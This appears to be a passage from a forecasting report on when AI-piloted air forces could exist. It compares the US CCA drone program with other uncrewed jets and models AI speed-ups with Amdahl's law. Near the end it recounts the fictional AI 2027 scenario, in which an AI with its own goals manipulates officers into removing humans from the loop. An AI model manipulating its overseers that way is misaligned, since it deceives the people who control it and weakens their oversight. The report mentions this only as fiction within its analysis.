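The main objection is that the low price may depend on limits that the Air Force will find hard to accept in a war with China. Army Recognition gives the YFQ-42A an estimated combat radius of more than 1,300 kilometers (about 800 miles). Guam, the main American base area in the western Pacific, is about 1,700 miles from Taiwan. A CCA with that radius couldn't fly from Guam to a battle over Taiwan and back, and neither current type can refuel in the air. It would have to use bases much closer to China, such as those on Okinawa,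 which are within reach of far more Chinese missiles.

Both CCAs need runways to take off and land, which makes this worse, because a missile that craters a runway can ground a $25 million drone as easily as an F-35. Spreading the jets over many small airfields, as the EOU practiced at Creech, would reduce the risk, but the Air Force would have to supply and protect each one. The XQ-58A didn't need a runway because it launched from a rail and landed by parachute, but it was smaller than the Air Force wanted for a CCA.

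The Air Force could ask for more range, but a longer-range jet costs more because it needs more fuel and usually a bigger airframe and engine. White has said that officials are weighing price against range, payload and fuel. If they decide that the current jets can't reach the fight often enough, they may stop well short of 500 and wait for a better one. The range problem therefore threatens the 500 target more than the 150 target, because the Air Force can make good use of 150 jets from its existing bases, while a fleet of 500 makes sense only if most of them can get to a major war.

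## Checking the schedule against other programs

CCA has been unusually fast up to its production order and first missile shots, but delays in programs like it often appear later. The Navy's MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker, also started quickly and is now about five years late. To judge whether CCA is fast or just too early in its life to show delays, a forecaster has to compare it with other programs at the same milestones and account for programs that never reached them.

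### What the 12-year average measures

Major American weapon programs take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). GAO counts from the start of a program to initial operational capability, when the first units can operate and maintain the weapon. CCA hasn't reached that point, so the 16 months from the Air Force picking its builders to the first CCA flight can't be compared directly with GAO's average.

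A fairer comparison uses the Air Force's promise of an operational capability before the end of the decade. If the service delivers it at the end of 2029, CCA will have taken 68 months from the April 2024 awards. The 43 major programs that had already reached initial operational capability took 132 months on average. CCA would then be about twice as fast as the average, which is impressive but much less than nine times as fast.

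Even this comparison favors CCA, because it sets CCA's planned 68 months against the 132 months that other programs actually took. Another 17 programs that haven't reached the milestone expect to take 149 months on average. GAO's headline figure seems to describe this slower group, since the average for both groups together is about 137 months, or a little over 11 years.

The averages also mix aircraft with submarines, satellites and missiles, and a simple uncrewed jet ought to take less time than a submarine. But they leave out 15 of the 75 major programs, which have either no date or a classified one. GAO found six programs still working out new dates, most of them because of long delays, so the true average is probably longer.

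GAO's report doesn't assess CCA separately, so it can't be used to confirm that the Air Force's dates are realistic. But forecasters can easily apply its method to CCA. GAO examines the steps that lead up to an operational capability, and in 2026 it found eight programs that had postponed steps such as operational testing but kept roughly the same official finish dates. If the Air Force chooses its main supplier of mission autonomy well after summer 2027 and still promises a working unit by 2029, forecasters should trust that date less.

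The Pentagon has tried to speed up weapons development with a rapid pathway meant to produce a prototype or a usable weapon within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology, meaning technology below level 7 on the Pentagon's nine-level readiness scale. Eight of those were still on the pathway, and seven of the eight still had immature technology. The F-15EX fighter, which began with mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years.

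GAO recommends that rapid programs either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed. CCA partly fits this advice, because its builders started with existing designs and the Air Force is buying the less mature part, mission autonomy, under other contracts. This is a good reason to expect the aircraft on time, but a weaker reason to expect a working unit on time, because the unit will also need the mission autonomy.

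A production order doesn't mean that an aircraft has finished testing. The Air Force decided in April 2026 to start producing its T-7 training jet, but doesn't expect to finish most of the development testing until April 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*.

### Five programs at the same milestones

Other large uncrewed jets are a better comparison than submarines. The table compares CCA with the MQ-25, Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, Turkey's Kizilelma and China's GJ-11, a stealthy ground-attack drone. An asterisk marks entries based on claims by the manufacturer or the government that owns the aircraft. First flights have no asterisk because they are easy to photograph, which makes them hard to fake.

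| Aircraft | First flight | First air-to-air missile shot | First delivery for operational use | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (United States) | August 2025 (YFQ-42A), October 2025 (YFQ-44A) | July and November 2026, at simulated targets* | None announced | How to carry out a task; a human approves each shot* |
| MQ-25 (US Navy) | September 2019 (demonstrator), April 2026 (developmental aircraft) | None, because it is a tanker | None; operational capability expected in February 2029 | Very little; it follows a plan made before takeoff |
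| MQ-28 (Australia) | February 2021 | 8 December 2025; destroyed a real target drone* | None announced; ten operational aircraft planned by 2028 | Where to fly for the shot; a human approves it* |
| Kizilelma (Turkey) | December 2022 | 29 November 2025; hit a real target drone* | November 2026, three aircraft* | Close formation flying*; its role in choosing targets is unclear |
| GJ-11 (China) | November 2013 (prototype) | None known | 2025* | Unclear; human operators took part in its first live strike* |

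CCA is the fastest of the three fighter-like programs from first flight to first missile shot. Its YFQ-44A took about 8 months and its YFQ-42A about 15, while the Kizilelma took 35 and the MQ-28 57. But the CCA jets fired at targets that existed only as data, and the other two hit real drones.

Different priorities may also explain part of the gap. Boeing (2025) claims that it took under eight months to develop, integrate and test everything the MQ-28 needed to fire its missile. If so, Australia spent most of the 57 months on other work, and the Air Force is ahead partly because it wanted a missile shot sooner.

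CCA is fast by American standards, but Turkey delivered an uncrewed combat jet to a military customer sooner, and China may have too.

### The MQ-25: a quick start and a late finish

In 2019 the MQ-25 looked at least as promising as CCA does now. Boeing won the contract in August 2018, and its demonstrator first flew on 19 September 2019, according to Army Recognition's *US Navy's first representative MQ-25A Stingray tanker drone completes first flight*. The time from contract to first flight was less than 13 months, compared with 16 for the YFQ-42A. Boeing had built the demonstrator before it won the contract, much as General Atomics had already flown the XQ-67A. The demonstrator later refueled three types of Navy aircraft in flight.

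The Navy planned to fly the developmental aircraft, the version closer to what it would buy, in 2021. In 2024 it hoped to do so in spring 2025, according to Aviation Today (2026). The aircraft first flew on 25 April 2026. Defense One's *Navy’s drone refueler notches first flight* (2026) reports that the planned date for initial operational capability moved from 2024 to 2026, then to 2027, and is now February 2029.

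Most of the known causes have little to do with autonomy. The pandemic disrupted Boeing's suppliers, and the Pentagon recorded design and quality problems. Program officials told GAO that Boeing had trouble building the first test aircraft and proving that some parts met requirements. A 2025 strike at its St. Louis plant then delayed production of test aircraft by about seven months. Late software for the ground control station did add to the cost. But the main lesson is that building an uncrewed aircraft can take years longer than planned, even when its software only has to perform easy tasks.

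The MQ-25's software does have an easy job. A caption in Boeing's *MQ-25A Stingray cleared for low-rate initial production* (2026) describes the aircraft as carrying out its "predetermined mission plan". On its first flight it taxied, took off, flew and landed by itself, while pilots from Boeing and the Navy sent it commands from the ground (Boeing, 2026). In this report's terms, it has flight autonomy but no mission autonomy. An MQ-25 squadron would be a useful step toward trusting large uncrewed jets near people and ships, but it would not be an AI-piloted combat force.

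CCA will probably do better than the MQ-25, which has to survive catapult launches and landings on a moving ship and move around a crowded deck. The MQ-25 also lost most of its time between the first flights of its demonstrator and its developmental aircraft, which were more than six and a half years apart. The Air Force is already past that stage because the CCA prototypes were close to the production design from the start.

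The two programs also differ in scale. *Navy's MQ-25A Stingray secures Milestone C approval* (Lobeda, 2026), a Navy announcement, lists three aircraft in the first production batch, with options for three more and then five. The Air Force's first request should buy about 30 CCAs. The MQ-25 therefore provides little evidence about whether the CCA factories will meet their targets.

If the MQ-25 becomes operational in February 2029, it will have taken about 126 months from the contract, close to the 132-month average for the Pentagon's completed major programs. This suggests that the MQ-25 is very late against the Navy's original plan in large part because the plan was too optimistic.

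The last part of the MQ-25's schedule is more encouraging for CCA. The Navy expects to take 34 months to get from the developmental aircraft's first flight to an operational capability. If CCA took the same time from the YFQ-42A's first flight, it would be operational in June 2028. But the Navy's 34-month interval is also only planned, and GAO warns that the Navy will start producing the MQ-25 before it has finished testing the aircraft, which could cause further delays.

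### Australia and Turkey

The MQ-28 is the closest foreign equivalent of a CCA. Boeing built it in Australia to fly with crewed aircraft. For its missile shot in December 2025, the MQ-28, an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A radar plane took off from separate places. An operator on the E-7A took control of the MQ-28, while the F/A-18F found and tracked the target and shared its position. The MQ-28 adjusted its own position, waited for the E-7A operator's permission and fired. The Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025) confirms that the MQ-28 destroyed the target.

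Unlike the CCA shots, this test required a real sensor to follow a real aircraft, but it didn't show whether an MQ-28 could find a target itself.

In a later test, the MQ-28 dropped a small guided bomb on a ground target. Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026) reports that the jet maneuvered itself into a good release position before a Boeing operator on the ground authorized the attack.

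Australia has been much slower to build a fleet of MQ-28s. In February 2026, five years after the first flight, it had eight early aircraft in testing. It planned to have ten operational aircraft by 2028, and Boeing's factory was due to start work in 2027 (Arthur, 2026, *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones*). The ten seem to be nine Block 2 aircraft and one Block 3, which the Australian government calls a prototype. Australia's program shows that a country can have a capable uncrewed jet, a successful missile shot and government support, and still be years from having enough aircraft to matter in a large war. Its small fleet isn't evidence that CCA production will be slow, because Australia is a much smaller buyer than the United States.

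Turkey moved faster. Baykar, which makes the Kizilelma, published the concept in July 2021 and flew the aircraft 17 months later, earlier than it had promised, according to Anadolu Agency's *Türkiye’nin ilk insansız savaş uçağı KIZILELMA envantere girdi*. It delivered the first three aircraft to the Turkish military on 19 November 2026. The program took 64 months from public concept to delivery, less than half the American average, though GAO would also count the time until a unit was ready to use the aircraft.

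TurDef's *Two KIZILELMA Unmanned Fighters Set for Delivery in 2026* reported that Baykar planned to deliver two aircraft in the first quarter of 2026, but even in this fast program they arrived about eight months late. The delay is small for a fighter program, but it came after five prototypes, a successful missile shot and several years of flying.

Baykar says the Kizilelma had flown 600 sorties by the first delivery, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s Kızılelma unmanned fighter jet enters service*. The YFQ-42A's autopilot had made only about 43 flights when the Air Force ordered the jet into production. The Air Force has time to catch up, since an order comes well before a delivery, but it committed to the jet after very little flying. A forecaster could reasonably ask how many flights CCA has made when the first operational unit gets its jets.

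Of the three missile shots, the Kizilelma's probably tested the aircraft's own equipment the most. Yaylali, in *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile*, reports that a Turkish radar, the Murad 100-A, detected the jet-powered target. The Kizilelma carries that radar in its nose, so it could find the target itself, whereas the MQ-28 relied on a crewed fighter.

The Kizilelma's degree of autonomy is harder to establish. Baykar's *BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA STRIKES WITH SUPERSONIC MISSILE* describes two of the jets flying in close formation with an "autonomous combat pilot". Keeping formation requires precise flying and good coordination, but the phrase suggests much more. Baykar may have a commercial reason to use it, because the company sells drones abroad and buyers may pay more for a jet with an autonomous pilot than for one with a good autopilot.

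Claims to be first deserve similar caution. Boeing says the MQ-28 was the first autonomous aircraft to complete an air-to-air engagement with an AIM-120. Baykar says the Kizilelma was the first uncrewed fighter to hit a jet-powered target with a long-range missile. In February 2026 the Turkish missile maker Roketsan said another Baykar drone had made the first interception by any armed drone. Janes pointed out that Baykar had announced the Kizilelma's hit three months earlier. Almost any program can claim a first if the category is narrow enough, so forecasters should ignore who was first and look at what each test required.

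### China's uncrewed combat jets

The GJ-11 has the longest history of any aircraft in the table. Its prototype, Sharp Sword, first flew in November 2013. Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s unmanned Kizilelma fighter jet enters military service* (2026) says China put the GJ-11 into service in 2025, more than 11 years later. Baykar nevertheless calls the Kizilelma the first uncrewed fighter in service. Both claims can be true if the GJ-11, built mainly for ground attack, doesn't count as a fighter.

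Much of the recent information about China's GJ-11 drone comes from video that Chinese state television released on 9 November 2026, just before the Chinese air force's anniversary. Newdick (2026) reports in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* that China was publicizing the drone's first live-fire strike and its flights with crewed J-16 and J-20 fighters. If the GJ-11 works with those fighters, China already has an operational aircraft doing part of what the US Air Force wants from CCA. But video of aircraft flying together doesn't show whether a fighter pilot was directing the drone.

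Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026), a Chinese account of the strike, says that two drone operators scored a hit with their first shot. This suggests that humans controlled the weapon, but doesn't show how much of the flying they did. A remotely piloted GJ-11 would still be dangerous, but it would belong with the Reaper drone in a forecast of AI-piloted forces. Its link to the ground would also be an obvious target for jamming.

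Even less is known about the newer Chinese designs. State television showed two unnamed stealth drones at the Zhuhai airshow site in early December 2026, one of which had appeared in the September 2025 parade. Liang (2026), in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention*, describes speculation that they could be anything from fighter wingmen to practice targets. Observers who can't tell whether a drone is a combat aircraft or a target can't judge how good its software is.

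Two other displays at the show are easy to misread. In *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations*, Fan and Liang (2026) present one of them, a pair of models of a light fighter with crewed and uncrewed versions, as a concept. The other consists of upgraded CH-7 and CH-9 combat drones. In *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, Zhao (2026) says their maker planned to bring full-scale operational aircraft, but also that the show features export models in particular, so a drone displayed there may be for sale without being in Chinese service.

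China's secrecy should make forecasters less certain in both directions. China has strong AI companies and good reason to hide its best work, so its software may be more capable than it has shown. It may also be parading airframes whose software is years behind. The best public evidence would be satellite images of many of these jets at ordinary air bases, followed by regular exercises with crewed fighters. Unlike a parade, that would at least show that China had units flying them.

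### The programs missing from the table

The table includes only aircraft from programs that are still active. Cancelled programs are more likely to have been going badly, so leaving them out makes success look quicker and more likely than it is.

In an invented example, ten programs start in the same year. Four deliver after five years, three deliver after ten, and governments cancel the other three. After seven years, only four of the ten have delivered anything. A forecaster who looked only at the seven that eventually deliver would expect a new program to take just over seven years, because that is their average.

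Uncrewed combat jets have done worse. Six well-known ones first flew between 2002 and 2013: the American X-45A, X-47A and X-47B, the French-led nEUROn, Britain's Taranis and China's Sharp Sword. Only Sharp Sword led to an aircraft in service. The list isn't complete, and several of these jets were experiments that nobody intended to mass-produce, so one in six is too low an estimate of CCA's chances. CCA also already has production contracts, which J-UCAS and Skyborg never got.

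Restarting a program under a new name also hides failures. The Maritime Executive's *One Step Forward, One Step Back for U.S. Navy's Next Carrier-Based Drone* (2026) dates the Navy's planning for carrier drones to 2000. If the MQ-25 arrives in 2029, the Navy will have needed 29 years to get a carrier drone, though the MQ-25 program itself will have lasted less than 11.

A production order lowers the risk of cancellation without removing it. GAO lists three major programs that the Pentagon had ended or was considering ending after more than five, seven and 13 years of development. The Army had already begun to buy one of them, the M-10 Booker armored vehicle. Programs like these don't count toward average delivery times, however long they ran. A forecaster should therefore estimate separately how likely CCA is to produce an operational force and how long that will take if it does.

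The surviving programs aren't fully independent either. The US Air Force supported the MQ-28's missile test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*, and Boeing makes both the MQ-28 and the MQ-25. With only five partly connected cases, we can use them to rule out an absurd forecast but not to support a precise one.

### Small drones in Ukraine

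Drones in the war in Ukraine provide an alternative benchmark, and they are developing much faster than Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Both sides use small explosive drones in enormous numbers, and some have software that takes over for the last part of an attack. Typically, a human flies the drone toward the front by video and picks out a vehicle. The software then tracks the vehicle in the video and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Developers can try a new version at the front, see how it fails and send out a better one within weeks or months.

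This benchmark gives some support to the view that AI-piloted air forces are nearly here and that the CCA program is just slow. Ukraine has shown that soldiers will quickly accept AI guidance when the alternative is losing the drone to jamming, and that armed forces can change software far faster than most weapon programs do. Peacetime rules and habits probably account for some of CCA's schedule, and a war could remove them.

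But small drones are easier to field for reasons that have little to do with bureaucracy, most importantly that they don't have to come back. An attack drone needs no landing gear, no mechanics and no proof that it will still fly safely after hundreds of hours. A CCA has to take off from a runway, share airspace with crewed aircraft, and land in good enough condition to fly again.

Losing a small drone in testing also costs much less than losing a CCA. A workshop that destroyed 50 drones a week, at $1,000 each, would spend $2.6 million in a year and learn from 2,600 flights. A single CCA costs roughly ten times as much as that whole year of testing.

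The software's job is simpler too. It often has to follow one vehicle, chosen by a human, on a camera image for a few seconds. A CCA may have to deal with an aircraft dozens of miles away that appears only as an uncertain radar track, while keeping clear of its own side and saving enough fuel to get home. The war also gives drone developers real targets and jamming every day, while CCA developers have to rely on simulators, test ranges and guesses about Chinese equipment.

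Small drones can't replace CCAs in the war the Air Force is most worried about. A short-range drone that works well over a front line in Ukraine can't cross hundreds of miles of the Pacific or catch a fighter. Larger one-way drones can fly that far, but most attack fixed ground targets, which is much easier than fighting aircraft.

The Ukrainian pace is therefore a reasonable benchmark for how quickly companies could improve CCA's mission autonomy once the jets are flying regularly and airmen are reporting faults, but a poor one for building jets, training mechanics or preparing bases. A forecast also depends heavily on what counts as an AI-piloted aircraft. If a small drone that steers itself for the last few seconds of flight counts, such aircraft are already being used in a major war, and a forecast would only have to estimate how many there are.

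## Estimating when AI-piloted forces could exist

The United States will probably have at least 150 CCAs with working mission autonomy in about 2031, and a CCA force that can fight without crewed fighters in about 2035. Either date could be wrong by several years. Much depends on how much time better AI can save on the remaining work, which published AI forecasts rarely discuss in detail.

### What AI scenarios assume about weapons

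*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a story about how AI might develop over the following few years, gives the most concrete dates. In the story, the Pentagon is buying more from the leading AI company in late 2026, but its own procurement process slows everything down. By December 2027, the company has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

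In one of the story's two endings, new weapons arrive very quickly. During 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and governments waive the usual rules. By the end of that year the zones are making a million robots a month. By 2029 both countries have new missiles, new interceptors and swarms of insect-sized drones.

AI 2027 bases its forecast of industrial conversion on the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. It forecasts that a superintelligence would manage the switch faster, partly by directing human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. It also notes that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a robot economy might double in size about once a year. AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it,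 and states that AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster than in its scenario.

So far AI has improved somewhat more slowly than in the *AI 2027* story. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65 percent of the story's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

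In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought their dates forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They forecast that an AI good enough to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was a study of the AI company Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, from which they estimate that AI is already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

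These forecasts are about research and office work, so estimating a date for weapons also requires adding the time it takes to build, test and field them.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected superintelligence to compress decades of military progress into a few years. He compared the effect to the 1991 Gulf War, in which better technology gave the American-led side a lopsided victory. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. It is more useful on what automated forces would change than on when they will arrive, but its point that past coups have succeeded with small forces does affect the forecast. A few dozen armed jets that obey one person could be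 dangerous at home long before there are enough of them to matter in a war with China.

*AI 2027*'s account of the arms buildup moves from superintelligence to new weapons in about a year, without drawing on CCA or any other real aircraft program. CCA can partly fill that gap by showing how long each stage of this kind of work takes when people do it now.

### Which steps better AI can shorten

| Step | How much better AI could shorten it | What would still take time |
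|---|---|---|
| Designing the aircraft | A lot | Wind tunnel tests, waiting for parts |
| Writing mission autonomy | A lot | Agreeing on what pilots want it to do |
| Simulation | A lot | Learning how enemy radars and missiles really behave |
| Flight tests | Somewhat | Preparing jets, booking test ranges, recovering from crashes |
| Building the jets | Somewhat | Engines, tooling, trained workers |
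| Training pilots and mechanics | A little | Practice with real aircraft |
| Money and political approval | Very little | Congress's yearly votes, decisions about who may fire |

The first three steps are mostly reasoning and writing, and AI is already good at both. An AI could try thousands of wing shapes or rewrite a targeting program overnight, but it can't make an engine supplier's furnace run faster or get a budget through Congress.

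Flight testing is the hardest step to classify. Better AI could choose more informative flights and find the cause of a fault within minutes of landing, and a better simulator would catch some faults before takeoff. But engineers usually have to fly the aircraft to check that the simulator is right. A good AI reviewer might well have caught the YFQ-42A's weight-and-balance error before takeoff, so some of the time now spent on test flights goes to finding software mistakes.

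### A formula for the speed-up

If AI speeds up only part of a project, the rest limits how much sooner the project can finish:

*new time = T × [(1 − p) + p/s]*

Here *T* is the original time, *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share gets done. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

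For CCA, *T* is the 68 months from the April 2024 awards to December 2029, when the Air Force is supposed to have its 150 jets. Nobody has measured *p*. One way to guess it is by estimating how many months of each part of the schedule went, or will go, mainly into design, software and simulation.

| Part of the schedule | Months | Months AI could speed up (a guess) |
|---|---|---|
| Contract to first flight | 16 | 10 |
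| First flight to production order | 10 | 3 |
| Production order to 150 jets | 42 | 14 |
| Total | 68 | 27 |

That makes *p* about 0.4. If AI did this share of the work ten times faster, the program would take 68 × (0.6 + 0.04), or about 44 months. Even if AI did it instantly, the other 60 percent would take about 41 months.

Since *p* is an assumption, it is worth varying. The table gives the new length of the program in months.

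| Share AI speeds up (*p*) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61 | 56 | 54 |
| 0.4 | 54 | 44 | 41 |
| 0.6 | 48 | 31 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 41 | 19 | 14 |

If AI can speed up 40% of the schedule (*p* = 0.4), making that work instant rather than ten times faster saves less than three more months. Raising *p* to 0.6 while keeping the tenfold speedup saves about a year. People who disagree about when AI will transform weapons should therefore focus less on how capable the AI will be and more on which steps it can speed up.

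By the same formula, *AI 2027* has to assume that AI speeds up at least 82 percent of the work to finish a 68-month program in 12 months, even if AI does that work instantly. If AI does it ten times faster, the share rises to about 92 percent. That would have to include most of the factory work, flight testing and political approval. In the story it does, because AI runs the factories and governments waive the rules. Readers who doubt this should expect new weapons to arrive years after superintelligence rather than soon after it.

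Speed-ups in AI research don't carry over directly to aircraft. *AI 2027* describes a June 2027 in which AI makes algorithmic progress ten times as fast while computing power grows at its normal rate, and AI progress as a whole goes about five times as fast. This is possible because better algorithms can make up for a shortage of computing power. In an aircraft program, better code can't make up for a missing engine. If AI did half the work on CCA ten times as fast and the other half took as long as before, the program would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

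The best argument against the formula is that *p* needn't stay fixed, because people reorganize work to avoid whatever is slowing them down. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) makes a similar point about AI research, where some economists had expected limited computing power for experiments to cancel out most of the gain from extra AI labor. Davidson argues that progress has already roughly doubled in speed without hitting that limit, which rules out the strongest versions of the view, though the limit could still appear later. Similarly, the Air Force might replace half its test flights with simulation once it trusted the simulator, or choose a design that uses easier parts. A rise in *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 over several years seems quite possible, but the Air Force would need to see successful programs before it trusted simulation that much.

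The formula also treats the steps as sequential, but the Air Force is building jets and developing mission autonomy at the same time. Suppose the factories need another 37 months to deliver 150 jets and the software needs 30. Finishing the software in three months wouldn't make the force ready any sooner. If the software needed 48 months instead, AI could save at most 11 months, because the jets would still take 37.

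By early December 2026, about 31 of CCA's 68 months had passed and most of the design work was done. The remaining work is largely production, so *p*, the share that AI can speed up, is probably closer to 0.2 for the rest of the program. A tenfold speed-up of that share, starting immediately, would cut the remaining 37 months to about 30, and the 150th jet would arrive in mid-2029 instead of at the end of that year. A country that began a new program at the start of 2028, with AI ten times faster than people at 40 percent of the work, would finish in about September 2031 if it had a head start like the one the United States had in April 2024.

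### Putting better software into existing jets

An air force can benefit from better AI by loading a stronger program into jets it already has. This is much quicker than designing a new jet, so it matters more for a forecast.

If software far better at air combat than today's became available at the start of 2028, fitting it to a CCA might take four months, since Anduril and Shield AI needed "several months" for a new pairing even with A-GRA, the common interface. Simulation and ground tests might take another three months, test flights five, and exercises with operational pilots six. These figures are guesses, but they total 18 months, so the new software would enter service in mid-2029. If AI did the first seven months of work ten times faster, the total would fall to about 12 months.

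The number of jets would then be the limit. The Air Force might have only the first few dozen production CCAs in mid-2029 but 500 in 2033, when the same software update could improve all of them within weeks of approval. Outsiders counting jets would not see the improvement. A large fleet with mediocre software therefore matters more than its current performance suggests, because better software could quickly make it much stronger.

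Better AI could help in two ways that people often confuse. It could write mission autonomy software and train it in simulation, in which case the program on the jet could still be small and specialized. Or it could pilot the jet itself, making the decisions during the flight. Piloting is harder because the largest AI models run in data centers, which a jet can't rely on when an enemy is jamming its radio. The jet has to carry its own computer, with limited power and cooling. For the next few years, AI will probably matter more as an engineer than as a pilot.

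The jets' sensors are another limit, because even very capable software can't identify an aircraft that its radar can't detect. CCAs can use tracking data from other aircraft, but a force meant to fight without crewed fighters would have fewer aircraft to supply it.

Air forces could also convert older crewed fighters, which far outnumber CCAs. The VENOM program suggests that conversion would be slow at first, since AI didn't control one of its F-16s until more than two years after the first ones arrived. CCAs avoid most of the conversion work because software already moves their controls.

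Once the jets and the interface are in place, building trust in the AI becomes the slowest step. Pilots have to learn what a new program will do, and the better it is, the more likely it is to surprise them. A pilot watching from another cockpit may not be able to tell whether an unusual maneuver is a brilliant tactic or a fault. Commanders could insist on months of exercises after every large update, which would use up much of the time the AI had saved.

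Fear could also make air forces skip those exercises. In *AI 2027*, an AI overcomes American officers' discomfort with taking humans out of the loop by convincing them that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. The officers' trust is misplaced because the AI has its own goals. The story is fiction, but the pressure is realistic, because an air force that believes its opponent has already handed control to software has a strong reason to stop testing early.

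### Why METR's trend doesn't give a date

METR also publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving, the "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

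That is very fast compared with CCA's schedule. The horizon would grow about threefold during one six-month phase of the contest to supply mission autonomy, and about tenfold over both phases. By the end of 2029, it would reach about 17 years of full-time human work.

METR mostly tests general AI models on software tasks done at a desk. The horizon doesn't measure how well a finished mission autonomy program fights, so its growth doesn't show that mission autonomy will also be ten times better in a year. But a model with a longer horizon could be better at engineering work for the companies that write mission autonomy, which is a good reason to expect faster progress from them.

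Success half the time is also much too low a standard for an armed jet. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task. If it completes 27-hour tasks half the time, it would complete tasks of about 24 minutes 99 percent of the time, and tasks of a little over two minutes 99.9 percent of the time. Real failures don't spread out this evenly, but higher reliability still generally means much shorter tasks, and a fleet making thousands of flights a year needs to succeed at least 99.9 percent of the time.

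AI has improved most at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, notes that when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the results useful. Combat falls in between. AI can practice as much as needed because a simulator can check who won a simulated fight, but people have to judge whether the simulated enemy resembles a real one.

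Even for software, equal steps on METR's scale aren't equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A tenfold increase next year could therefore mean a larger or smaller improvement in engineering than the last one did.

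METR's time horizon trend looks fairly solid. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

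A larger problem is that the tests may not reflect real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. If AI improved as quickly at real work as on the tests, its performance at real work would lag by only about a year and a half. Naam finds that it has improved more slowly at real work at OpenAI, so the gap there is growing.

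The time it takes to correct a fault in a CCA is the useful measure for a forecaster. Suppose the companies need two days to find the cause, three to write a correction and five to run simulations, then wait 20 days for ground tests, approval and a flight. If AI did the first ten days' work in one day, the cycle would shrink from 30 days to 21. Even if METR's horizon doubled ten more times, the cycle would still take at least 20 days because of that wait. The Air Force would have to change its approval process and test schedule to get the overnight corrections that Lieutenant Colonel Jensen hopes for.

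### Whether CCA is too slow a guide

CCA is a peacetime program, and most of its slow steps are slow partly because people choose to be careful. In a war, Congress could approve money in days, and the Air Force could accept more crashes and run its factories around the clock. The formula can include this if the other work also goes faster, by a factor *w*:

*new time = T × [p/s + (1 − p)/w]*

With *p* at 0.4, doubling the speed of the work AI doesn't affect would cut the program from 68 months to 48 without any help from AI. A tenfold AI speed-up in peacetime would cut it to 44 months, and the two together would cut it to about 23. A political decision to hurry could therefore shorten the program about as much as a breakthrough in AI, and forecasts based only on AI companies' progress would leave that out.

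Wartime urgency can speed up production only so much, though. American factories made roughly 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and more than 90,000 in 1944, but that increase took four years, and the aircraft were much simpler than a CCA. A short war over Taiwan might end before new factories could make any difference. The AI-piloted force in that war would depend on how many jets existed on the first day and how quickly they could get better software.

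AI-run factories are the strongest reason to think AI-piloted air forces could exist sooner than an estimate based on CCA would predict. If robots could build factories and more robots, production would no longer depend on trained workers, and the output of CCAs could double every year. Factories that made 150 jets in the first year would make a total of 1,050 over three years. If output kept doubling, there would soon be more jets than any air force could find bases for.

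But this only begins once the robots exist in large numbers, and ordinary factories have to build the first ones. It also requires engines, radars and explosives, whose makers have their own bottlenecks. An AI that designs around scarce parts could help a lot, and a superintelligence may find shortcuts that nobody has thought of. A forecaster should give this outcome a real probability, concentrated in the years after AI can do nearly all expert work, rather than assume it will happen on schedule or not at all.

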